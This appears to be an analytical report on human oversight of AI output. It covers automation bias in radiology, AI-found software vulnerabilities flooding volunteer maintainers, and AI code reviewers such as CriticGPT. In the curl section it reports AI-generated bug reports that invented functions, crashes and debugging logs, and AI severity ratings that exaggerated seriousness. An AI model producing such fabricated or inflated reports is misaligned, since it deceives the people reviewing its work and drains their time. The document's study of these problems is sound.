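The experiment did not include unaided reading, so the gap of up to 60 percentage points combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. But the inexperienced radiologists used the suggestions poorly. If the table's percentages hold for the 40 later mammograms, this group rated about 62% correctly and would have scored 70% by copying every suggestion. The very experienced group scored about 71%.

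In another experiment, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, first unaided and then three times with results from an invented AI system. Each time, they decided whether the patient needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. The invented system labelled each X-ray normal or abnormal and was wrong about 12 of them. Four of these were cancers labelled normal. The radiologists missed 2.7% of them unaided and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the false results. The other eight were healthy patients labelled abnormal. The radiologists wanted a scan for 51.4% of these unaided and for 80.5% to 86.0% with the false results. The researchers excluded one radiologist who saw through the deception, leaving five, so the figures for missed cancers come from only 20 decisions in each condition.

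False alarms had a narrower effect in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without marks from a commercial product, which raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans. Without the marks, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that there was no aneurysm at the site of the false alarm. With the marks, they were certain in only seven, and their recommendations for a further MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the marks.

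The same software also helped the beginners, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without its marks and all of them with the marks. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few scans this could be chance. A hospital might well accept lower specificity in return for fewer missed aneurysms, since a missed aneurysm can be fatal and an unnecessary MRI scan usually is not.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined screening in which a second reader sees the first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI system rather than a person, possibly because readers are more willing to contradict a machine than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI system (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because it had lower specificity than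 the human first readers.

### Missing what the software missed

Errors of omission were a concern long before current AI. Mammography software has marked suspicious areas for decades, and Alberdi and colleagues tested what happened when it failed to mark a cancer. Readers who had the software recognised 21% of these cancers, compared with 46% for a different group who read without it.

In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) studied such prompts on a much larger and more realistic set of mammograms from 1996. Readers recalled 97 of 119 women (82%) when a prompt correctly marked the cancer, but only 29 of 193 (15%) when it did not. Most of this difference probably comes from how hard the cancers were to see rather than from bias, since many of the unmarked cancers came to light only years later and may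 have been barely visible in 1996, to people or software. The researchers took the 29 recalls as a sign that missing prompts had not misled the readers, but they had no unaided readings by the same people, so they couldn't tell how many more cancers these readers would have found without prompts.

For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. At least six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial AI system that marked every area to which it gave a suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100.

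The researchers chose the mammograms so that the set contained many of the software's own mistakes, rather than inventing errors. The software had correctly marked 26 of the cancers and missed 14. It had raised false alarms on 14 mammograms of healthy women and correctly left 6 unmarked.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity for the 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity for the 14 healthy women with false alarms | 21% | 39% |
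| Fixations per second, cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of each fixation, false alarms | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

A typical reader found about ten of the 14 cancers alone but only five or six with the software. The readers had already shown they could see these cancers, so difficulty can't explain the drop. False alarms did no measurable harm, and readers cleared more healthy women with the software than without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three false prompts. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the AI.

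In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes Taib's explanation that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. But readers made only about one fewer fixation (a pause of the gaze on one spot) per half-minute of reading, which seems small compared with the loss of nearly half the cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. As in the experiments on missing a second abnormality, the remedy would depend on whether readers never looked at the cancer or looked and dismissed it.

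The difference between missed cancers and false alarms is less certain than the loss itself. Every reader worked unaided first and with AI second. If readers had become less willing to recall women in the second round, they would also have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. A second unaided round would have tested this. The prompts also carried scores, and the three in AuntMinnie's example were only 10, 35 and 35 out of 100. A low score may have reassured readers about an area they would otherwise have found suspicious. The researchers mention that they used only one product and that the readers had little experience with it.

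False alarms misled the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment and the beginners in the aneurysm study, so they are not always harmless. The eye-tracking result most resembles that of the most experienced aneurysm readers, who were also not misled by false alarms. However, experience did not keep the mammogram readers from being misled by the software's omissions.

### When a long list looks complete

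A reviewer who sees 20 findings on one X-ray may reasonably assume that software so thorough would have reported any others. Many of the radiologists in the aneurysm study similarly trusted that the manufacturer had tuned their software for high sensitivity, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might have missed.

No experiment described here varied the length of the list, so the idea that longer lists cause more omissions is an inference, though the timings offer some support. Readers in the eye-tracking study took a median of 25 seconds with no prompts and 34 seconds with at least four. Even if they spent all nine extra seconds on the prompts, each prompt got little more than two seconds, and there was no extra time to search elsewhere. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 study, tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists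 using an ordinary AI system. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the flags are right and complete, but makes an unflagged cancer easier to miss.

Taib and colleagues advise developers to prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers may be able to dismiss false alarms. They also advise against increasing the number of prompts. These two aims conflict for any given model, because lowering its threshold catches more cancers but also produces more prompts. A developer would need a more accurate model to achieve both.

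### Fifteen findings at once

The experiments so far mostly covered one disease, with one suggestion or a few marks per case. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, first released in 2023), comes closer to a long list of findings. Its 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients, sometimes with an AI system's probability for each possible finding and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

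The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet on average their performance improved when they were shown the clinical history and not when they were shown the AI's predictions. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for the 15 findings that had AI predictions and counted how often each radiologist agreed with the experts about whether a finding was present. Agreement was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, or about 1.5 and 1.4 errors per X-ray across the 15 findings.

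Agarwal and colleagues attribute the poor result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which is called automation neglect. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose a condition is as likely to be present as absent, and a blurred shadow makes both the radiologist and the AI 70% sure that it is present. If the two opinions were independent evidence, the radiologist could multiply the odds (7 to 3 for each) and be 84% sure. But because both come from the same shadow, the AI's opinion adds nothing and the radiologist should remain 70% sure.

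In the researchers' model, automation neglect alone would only make the AI less useful than it could be, but double counting can make it harmful. The radiologists improved when the AI was highly confident but got worse when it was uncertain. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people change their beliefs after AI recommendations, also finds automation neglect.

Radiologists who neglect an AI's advice on average can still be misled by particular errors. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the radiologists and measured how far their probability estimates were from the experts' on a scale of 0 to 100. When the AI was within 20 points of the experts, its help reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by 16.8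 points. Only 371 assessments involved AI errors that large, compared with 176,130 in which the AI was within 20 points, but errors of 20 to 80 points also made the radiologists less accurate.

For errors of the same size, the radiologists did worse when the AI overestimated a probability than when it underestimated one, which seems to contradict the eye-tracking study. Moderate underestimates were associated with an improvement. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from this, because the AI's error is related to how likely the finding was and to what the radiologist already thought.

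The display may also explain part of the difference. These radiologists saw a probability for every finding, including unlikely ones, and had to enter their own. When the AI missed a nodule, it showed a low probability beside the word "lesion", which still made the radiologist consider whether there was one. In the mammography study, a missed cancer had no mark. If this explanation is right, asking for a separate answer on every finding could reduce omissions, but the experiments on spoken and written checklists are a reason to test it first. Giving separate answers for 124 findings would also take a long time.

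Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital would do best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, unless radiologists learn to properly combine the AI's opinion with their own. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author, and Eric Topol similarly argue for separate roles in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, though they think complete automation isn't optimal. Dividing the work avoids having a person defer to the AI's list, but nobody then reviews the cases that go to the AI alone.

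### Do the experiments contain too many errors?

An obvious objection is that real systems are wrong less often than the ones in these studies.

| Experiment | Cases with a wrong AI result |
|---|---|
| Suggested mammogram ratings | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Invented results for chest X-rays | 12 of 90 (13%) |
| Marks on brain scans | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mammograms with eye-tracking | 28 of 60 (47%) |

The objection is fairly weak for false alarms. In the comparison of seven chest X-ray products in Sheffield, between 72% and 98% of the tumour alerts were wrong. The objection is much stronger for missed disease. The AI in the eye-tracking study had missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%), but the researchers chose those 14 because the AI had missed them.

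Whether the software does more good than harm depends on its miss rate. Let m be the share of cancers it misses, h the drop in readers' sensitivity for those cancers, and g the gain for the rest. Readers find more cancers with the software if g × (1 − m) is greater than h × m. With h at 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking study, and m at 35%, the gain on the other cancers must exceed 17 points. If the software misses only 10%, a gain of 3.6 points is enough. Readers with the same automation bias can therefore find fewer cancers with the software in an experiment but more in a clinic, if the software misses a smaller share there.

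There is good evidence of such a benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening in Sweden with 105,934 women. Readers with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, specificity was the same, and the reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Readers in the AI group may still have missed some cancers because the software did not flag them, but other gains outweighed those misses.

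Each error could also be more dangerous when errors are rare. Dratsch's radiologists had 12 chances to notice that the system was unreliable, whereas a radiologist whose software errs once a month has much less reason to doubt it. Disease is rarer in practice too, and Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard vision researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. An experiment in which two thirds of the women have cancer may therefore underestimate how often readers in ordinary screening would miss a cancer.

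Records from ordinary practice show that people come to trust an AI system more over time, but they don't show whether that trust is justified. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. Some radiologists rejected half of its positive findings while others accepted nearly all, and unless their patients were very different, the two groups can't have been using it equally well.

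### Reading first

Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends that radiologists form their own opinion before looking at the AI's. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on another answer. The Australian field study of the 124-finding model used this order, which mainly protects against omissions.

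Reading the image before seeing the AI's output may help less when the AI is wrong. In Rainey and colleagues' study, 94 students and radiographers diagnosed X-rays of the arm and hand before seeing the output of an AI system that was right about only 12 of 21 examinations. The output generally improved their accuracy, but not when it was wrong. In Agarwal and colleagues' project, 35 radiologists assessed each X-ray before seeing the AI's predictions. They also got a second look at the image, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reading first.

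Reading the original images before seeing the AI's marks also takes longer. The aneurysm readers looked at the marks first, and their average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. A hospital that reversed the order would probably lose much of that saving.

### Accountability

Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that people who feel accountable for their own decisions rely less on automation. His experiment did not test this, but the chest X-ray experiment tested a related question. In one condition the radiologists believed that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the hospital would delete it.

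Keeping the AI's result on record made them more likely to follow its false alarms (86.0% compared with 80.5%). They also missed more of the cancers that the AI called normal (33.0% compared with 26.7%), but this difference was not statistically significant. Disagreeing with the AI apparently felt riskier to them when its result was kept permanently. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study likewise said they would feel obliged, for legal reasons, to follow up the software's findings even when they doubted them.

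Accountability may therefore help or harm, depending on which mistakes the record exposes. If a file contains only the AI's opinion and the final decision, a radiologist who overrules a correct alert is exposed, while one who follows a wrong alert can blame the software. Saving the radiologist's own opinion before the AI's appears might correct this imbalance, since the file would then show both kinds of mistake. Pesapane recommends a written line for every disagreement, which would also help a department learn where its software fails. None of the experiments covered here tested either idea.

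### Showing confidence and location

Software can display its confidence in each finding. In Gilbert's study, prompts were larger where the software had stronger evidence. Readers were more likely to recall women with larger prompts, whether or not the women had cancer. Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability for every finding and still did worse with the AI when its predictions were uncertain, so showing a probability doesn't ensure that people use it correctly. Pesapane adds that a suspicion score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

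Software can also show which part of the image led to its suggestion. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI results. Automation bias occurred in 36.1% of these cases without an explanation and in about 17% with a heatmap, which colours the areas that influenced the AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the rate among junior readers fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. In the chest X-ray experiment, missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% when the suspicious area was outlined on X-rays the AI marked as abnormal, perhaps because the outline left readers more attention for the other images. But the outline always came in the last session, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

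A heatmap does not guarantee that reviewers will catch a wrong suggestion. The interface in Dratsch's study included one, and accuracy still fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong. A heatmap can also make a wrong finding look more convincing. It can explain only what the software has reported, so it doesn't directly help the reviewer notice a finding the software missed.

### Training

The readers in Gilbert's study trained with the prompts for two months before it began. Cancers made up a quarter of their first practice sets but only 5% of the last, which was closer to the ordinary rate of disease, so that they would learn to dismiss false prompts. The design was sensible, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with AI training still followed a model's wrong advice. Yu and colleagues found that neither years of experience nor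 experience with AI tools reliably predicted who would benefit from the software.

Knowing one's own ability may matter more. Martin compared each radiologist's average confidence with their accuracy. Among radiologists who were about equally accurate alone, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. Being one standard deviation closer went with an extra half a percentage point of improvement, about as large as the AI's average benefit. This is only an association, and nobody in the study was trained to judge their own accuracy.

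## AI-found software flaws sent to volunteer maintainers

Software flaws are a favourable case for human review because a programmer can usually run the program and see whether it fails, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI finding often has no quick way to test it. Even so, the volunteer maintainers who review reported flaws are overwhelmed, and increasingly the reports are true.

Many of these reviewers are maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which commercial products rely on heavily. *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from the Linux Foundation project Alpha-Omega, cites 88,601 vulnerabilities published in the international CVE catalogue by 29 October 2026, 125.3% more than by the same date in 2025. A large share are in open-source projects, where mostly unpaid volunteers assess the reports and write and release the fixes.

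### What a maintainer does with a report

Security reports usually arrive privately, so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before a fix exists. The maintainer first tries to reproduce the problem by running the software as the report describes. If the software fails, the maintainer has to decide whether the cause is a vulnerability, which an attacker could use to do harm, or an ordinary bug. That depends on who can trigger the failure, how people use the software, and which dangers the project has committed to guarding against (its "threat model"). The maintainer also checks whether somebody has already reported the flaw. The maintainer then has to fix it without breaking anything else, release a new version, and publicly tell users to install it.

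Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool with many billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he writes that assessing each reported issue takes hours to days, but that the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed the flaw.

Maintainers have also felt obliged to answer every security report. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) recalls that when he led the security team for the programming language Go, he taught new colleagues that they could ignore ordinary bug reports and suggestions, but not vulnerability reports. People who reported vulnerabilities offered rare knowledge and kept it secret, so they deserved a prompt reply and credit. This custom worked when finding a flaw took a skilled person days, but it can overwhelm maintainers when anyone can produce a report with AI.

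### From invented reports to accurate ones

curl used to run a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. Generative AI first brought it a flood of invented reports. In one example Stenberg shows, the function that supposedly contained the flaw did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the record of the debugging session was made up. The report was polite and confident all the same.

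Such a report takes its sender almost no effort, so someone can profit from sending hundreds even if only one earns a reward, but the project has to examine every one. Stenberg describes the strain of telling people many times a day that their finding isn't real. On 1 February 2026, curl ended the bounty and left HackerOne, the platform that had handled its reports.

The reports resumed even though they no longer earned money, but now few were invented, and most were well written and technically correct. Stenberg calls this stage "High-Quality Chaos". He considers AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context, so a report can accurately describe a bug but wrongly call it a vulnerability. Duplicates also became common because several people ran the same tools on the same code.

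Stenberg says better reports take longer to assess. Presumably a maintainer can dismiss an invented report after finding that the function it describes doesn't exist, but has to study real code to assess an accurate one. Some of the improvement helps maintainers, since AI tools now build demonstrations of a flaw and can write patches and tests. But Stenberg says the reports curl receives rarely include a fix.

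Stenberg does not oppose AI, and curl uses it to analyse and review its own code. He lists more than two dozen other projects with the same overload, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, describes record use of the private reporting channel on GitHub, a site that hosts many open-source projects. According to the Japanese news site 窓の杜's *「GitHub」への非公開脆弱性報告が急増、トリアージが追いつかず* (2026), private reports in 2026 had reached 8.4 times the previous year's level by August, and projects had yet to deal with more than 40,000 of them, or 37.6% of the total.

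Stenberg also quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, security engineers would need 1,780 hours to review them, close to a working year for one person, at a cost of $128,000. The review would therefore cost about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting the cost of any fixes.

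### Project Glasswing

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gives companies and open-source organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself and reports any flaws to maintainers. Its dashboard showed the following running totals on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

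| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before anyone had checked them | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that Claude has produced. Six firms try to reproduce each candidate they receive, judge whether it is real and how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainer. They had reviewed only 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those, a much higher precision than most of the medical systems in earlier sections achieved. Anthropic asks the firms to prioritise the candidates that look most serious, so the 94.2% rate may not hold for the rest.

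Human review is also falling further behind. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from 8 October, when the company had over 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, the number of candidates had grown by nearly 9,000 and the number reviewed by a few hundred. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". At half an hour each, the 31,590 unreviewed candidates would take one person nearly eight years.

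The maintainers' backlog has grown too. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November it had reported 5,087 to 680 projects, and 629 had patches. The patched share rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without a patch also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At about 100 patches a month, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The outlook is probably better than that, because maintainers will decline to fix some of these flaws and many of the reports are recent.

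### The dispute over the figures

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is far more critical. It counts only 217 fixes, compared with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. It reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck attributes 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have exploited two of them. VulnCheck doubts the 94.2% figure because Anthropic does not deduct duplicates and withdrawn findings.

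VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its article ends with an advertisement for its products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, notes. KIberblick confirms the numbers but disputes VulnCheck's interpretation. The 217 are findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard counts 629 for which a patch exists, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. The ledger also excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix privately. Outsiders can't count those, so the ledger can't be used to measure the value of the whole project, and Anthropic's critics can't check any claim about the missing part either.

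Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck instead treats duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but a flaw that somebody else had already reported would normally count as withdrawn. So would a ledger entry that Anthropic replaced after editing its details. Neither label means that the AI reported a nonexistent bug, so it is reasonable to leave duplicates in a measure of accuracy.

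Duplicate reports still take up maintainers' time. Anthropic acknowledges that many findings it had already reported were duplicates, and it lowered three of its totals in November for this reason. In October it gave the number of unreviewed reports sent to maintainers as nearly 5,000, and in November as 3,225. Maintainers therefore seem to have received well over a thousand reports about bugs that Anthropic had listed elsewhere. VulnCheck puts duplicates at 4.4% of all candidates, but only findings in the ledger can be labeled as duplicates, and they make up 23% of the 7,349 findings there.

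In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) raised a separate complaint, that Anthropic had released few details and expected people to trust it, while almost none of the flaws had a patch. Anthropic withholds details to give maintainers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. For each finding in the ledger, it publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the full description. Outsiders can later use the hash to confirm that the description hasn't changed, but it doesn't show whether the finding was important.

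### Real, but not worth acting on

Anthropic's definition of a true positive includes bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, such as those outside the project's threat model or in code that rarely runs. Anthropic explains that outside firms can confirm that a bug is real, but only the maintainer can say whether the project will act on it. The 94.2% figure therefore measures whether findings are real, but maintainers also need to know whether they matter to the project.

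An AI model's severity ratings can differ widely from those of human reviewers. In a May 2026 update, Anthropic gave results for 1,752 findings that its model had rated as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, found that 165 were invalid. About three times as many, 493, were real but less serious than the model had judged, and the remaining 1,094 were both real and serious. KIberblick reports an analysis, cited by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

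curl's experience was worse. In May, according to KIberblick, Stenberg's team spent hours on five Mythos findings that had arrived labelled "confirmed" and ended up with one vulnerability of low severity. By November, Poireault reports, curl had received 45 reports through Glasswing. VulnCheck gives the results for the 34 that curl had published: 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were vulnerabilities of low severity, and nine still awaited a decision. Precision, in the sense of findings that are vulnerabilities, will therefore end up between 18% and 44%, depending on those nine.

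This doesn't refute the 94.2%. Some of the 19 may be real but harmless bugs, and the firms' standard would count at least some of those as true if they were a kind the maintainer wouldn't fix. VulnCheck also links the curl reports to a service in which maintainers receive findings without outside review. Curl is also atypical, because years of audits have probably removed most of its serious flaws and left minor ones for the AI to find. But curl's maintainers had to review the reports to establish any of this, and rejecting each of the 19 took work.

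Higher precision can help only a little at this point. Suppose a maintainer receives 20 reports, spends 45 minutes on each, and 94.2% are true. The work takes 15 hours, and on average about one report is false, so a perfect filter for false findings would save about 50 minutes. The maintainer would still spend the other 14 hours deciding which true findings matter, before anyone starts writing fixes. With medication alerts, where nearly all the warnings can be wrong, the same filter would remove almost all the work.

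Anthropic reported in May that some maintainers had asked it to send findings more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

### When the sender does the checking

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried to take on more of this work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, which had all received money from a GitHub security fund. *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, explains the pilot's steps.

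First, Microsoft's AI system, codenamed MDASH, scanned the code. Separate AI agents within the system look for flaws, debate them, validate them, remove duplicates, and test whether an attacker could use them (InfoQ, 2026). GitHub's security researchers then removed the remaining duplicates. Finally, seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that each flaw was real and worked out a fix. The maintainers received a private report only after this work was done.

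The senders spent their own time on all of this. 商傳媒 reports that the manual checking took an average of about two days per project, or 12 days in total. That is about one hour for each of the 99 reports if one researcher worked at a time, and about seven hours if all seven worked throughout. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 to 60 minutes before work on a fix could start. At that rate, 2,000 raw findings (the fewest that "thousands" could mean) would have taken the six projects at least 1,000 hours. The 99 reports would take 50 to 100 hours, and probably less, because the maintainer said the suggested fixes made the work much more efficient.

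By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time. Stenberg, by contrast, thinks the fix is usually the quick part. Projects may differ, or the Netty maintainer may have meant the whole process of testing and releasing a fix. Either way, the pilot could only prepare this work, because the maintainers are responsible for what goes into their software.

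Other programmes allow a rough comparison. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) gives the same Microsoft laboratory's results for the Linux kernel. The security company Trail of Bits publishes counts for its own AI-assisted search of 70 codebases. KIberblick runs a small programme, KIberschutz, that checks each finding and supplies evidence before reporting it.

| Programme | Reports sent | Fixed | Share fixed |
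|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Microsoft, Linux kernel | 59 | 38 | 64% |
| KIberschutz | 120 | about 96 | 80% |

The smaller programmes have higher shares, but the number of reports per project can't explain the difference by itself, because the pilot sent each project an average of 16 or 17 reports and Anthropic sent seven or eight. Careful checking and ready-made fixes probably account for part of it, particularly since Anthropic sent most of its reports without outside review. It also matters that the pilot's projects had received funding and were presumably expecting the reports, and that the programmes ran for different lengths of time. A fair test would randomly assign findings from one scan to arrive raw, checked, or checked with a fix, and compare the hours maintainers spent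 on each.

A strict filter can also discard real flaws, and the number of reports it passes doesn't show how many were lost. In Microsoft's tests, according to InfoQ, MDASH detected 96% of known past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and all of them in another. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* describes a test in which it found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in a piece of software, with no false alarms. The article also notes that Microsoft did not publish a false alarm rate for its real searches at the time, or how many candidates it had started with. Success on known and planted flaws is good evidence about the search, but weaker evidence about whether an unfamiliar flaw would get through review by several agents and then a busy researcher.

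On 8 October, Anthropic launched a scanning service that shifts the checking of findings to maintainers who request it. A reasonable argument for this is that people who know the code can judge importance better than an outside firm, and those who ask for everything have agreed to the work. The service suits projects with paid staff, but it may give a lone volunteer a longer list than they can ever get through.

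### Limiting the flow

Some projects have started to restrict what they accept. KIberblick reports that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, like ordinary bugs. This spares the team the secrecy and coordination that private reports require. But the rule relies on the sender's estimate of severity, which AI tools tend to exaggerate, so many minor flaws will still arrive privately. Less often, a sender will underrate a serious flaw, and its details will be public before a fix exists.

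Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused all security work from 17 September to 6 October, following a similar break by curl. Volunteers monitored the channels for emergencies, and none came. Three weeks without an emergency can't show that a longer pause would be safe, but they do suggest that few reports in an ordinary queue need an answer the week they arrive. However, the foundation still published a record 34 vulnerabilities in September, despite pausing partway through the month.

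GitHub now lets maintainers restrict who can propose changes to their code. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) argues that such limits reduce the volume of contributions but don't solve the problem of trust. In two well-known attacks on open-source software, the harmful releases came from accounts that the projects already trusted. Chiang thinks projects lack the capacity to review contributions.

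The main argument against limiting reports is that the flaws exist whether or not anyone reads about them. Catanzaro (2026), in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, writes that developers of GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, constantly make mistakes with serious consequences for users, because secure code is too hard to write in the programming languages they use. Attackers can search for those mistakes with the same AI tools.

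Valsorda accepts this but draws a different conclusion. He suggests that attackers probably face the same problem of sorting real flaws from apparent ones. And if maintainers can run the tools too, an unchecked report from a stranger gives them little they couldn't produce themselves. He considers such reports about as useful as raw language model output, unless the maintainer already has reason to trust the sender. He proposes that projects include AI analysis in the automatic checks on their own code, so they can decide how many findings to look at and when.

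## AI reviewers of code, and how many problems they should report

A project that runs AI analysis on its own code, as Valsorda proposes, can decide how many problems the AI reports. Programmers have long reviewed one another's changes before adding them to a program, but AI now writes code faster than people can review it. Software companies therefore have another AI read each change and comment on possible problems. This is a form of scalable oversight, in which one AI helps people check another's work. It relies on people finding it easier to judge a comment, such as "this crashes if the list is empty", than to find the problem themselves.

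### CriticGPT and its planted bugs

CriticGPT, an early AI code reviewer from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, criticised code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, but McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, expected that even experts would soon be unable to judge those answers reliably. CriticGPT quoted parts of the code and explained what was wrong with each, so one critique could contain several findings.

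Contractors produced CriticGPT's training data by inserting subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describing each bug as though they had found it in a review. They were also supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained one model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. Planting a bug gave the contractors a known problem to look for. With unaltered code, they agreed less often about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such code did much worse.

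CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's natural errors. The 63% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs. However, it may understate the benefit, since a person had already caught the natural errors.

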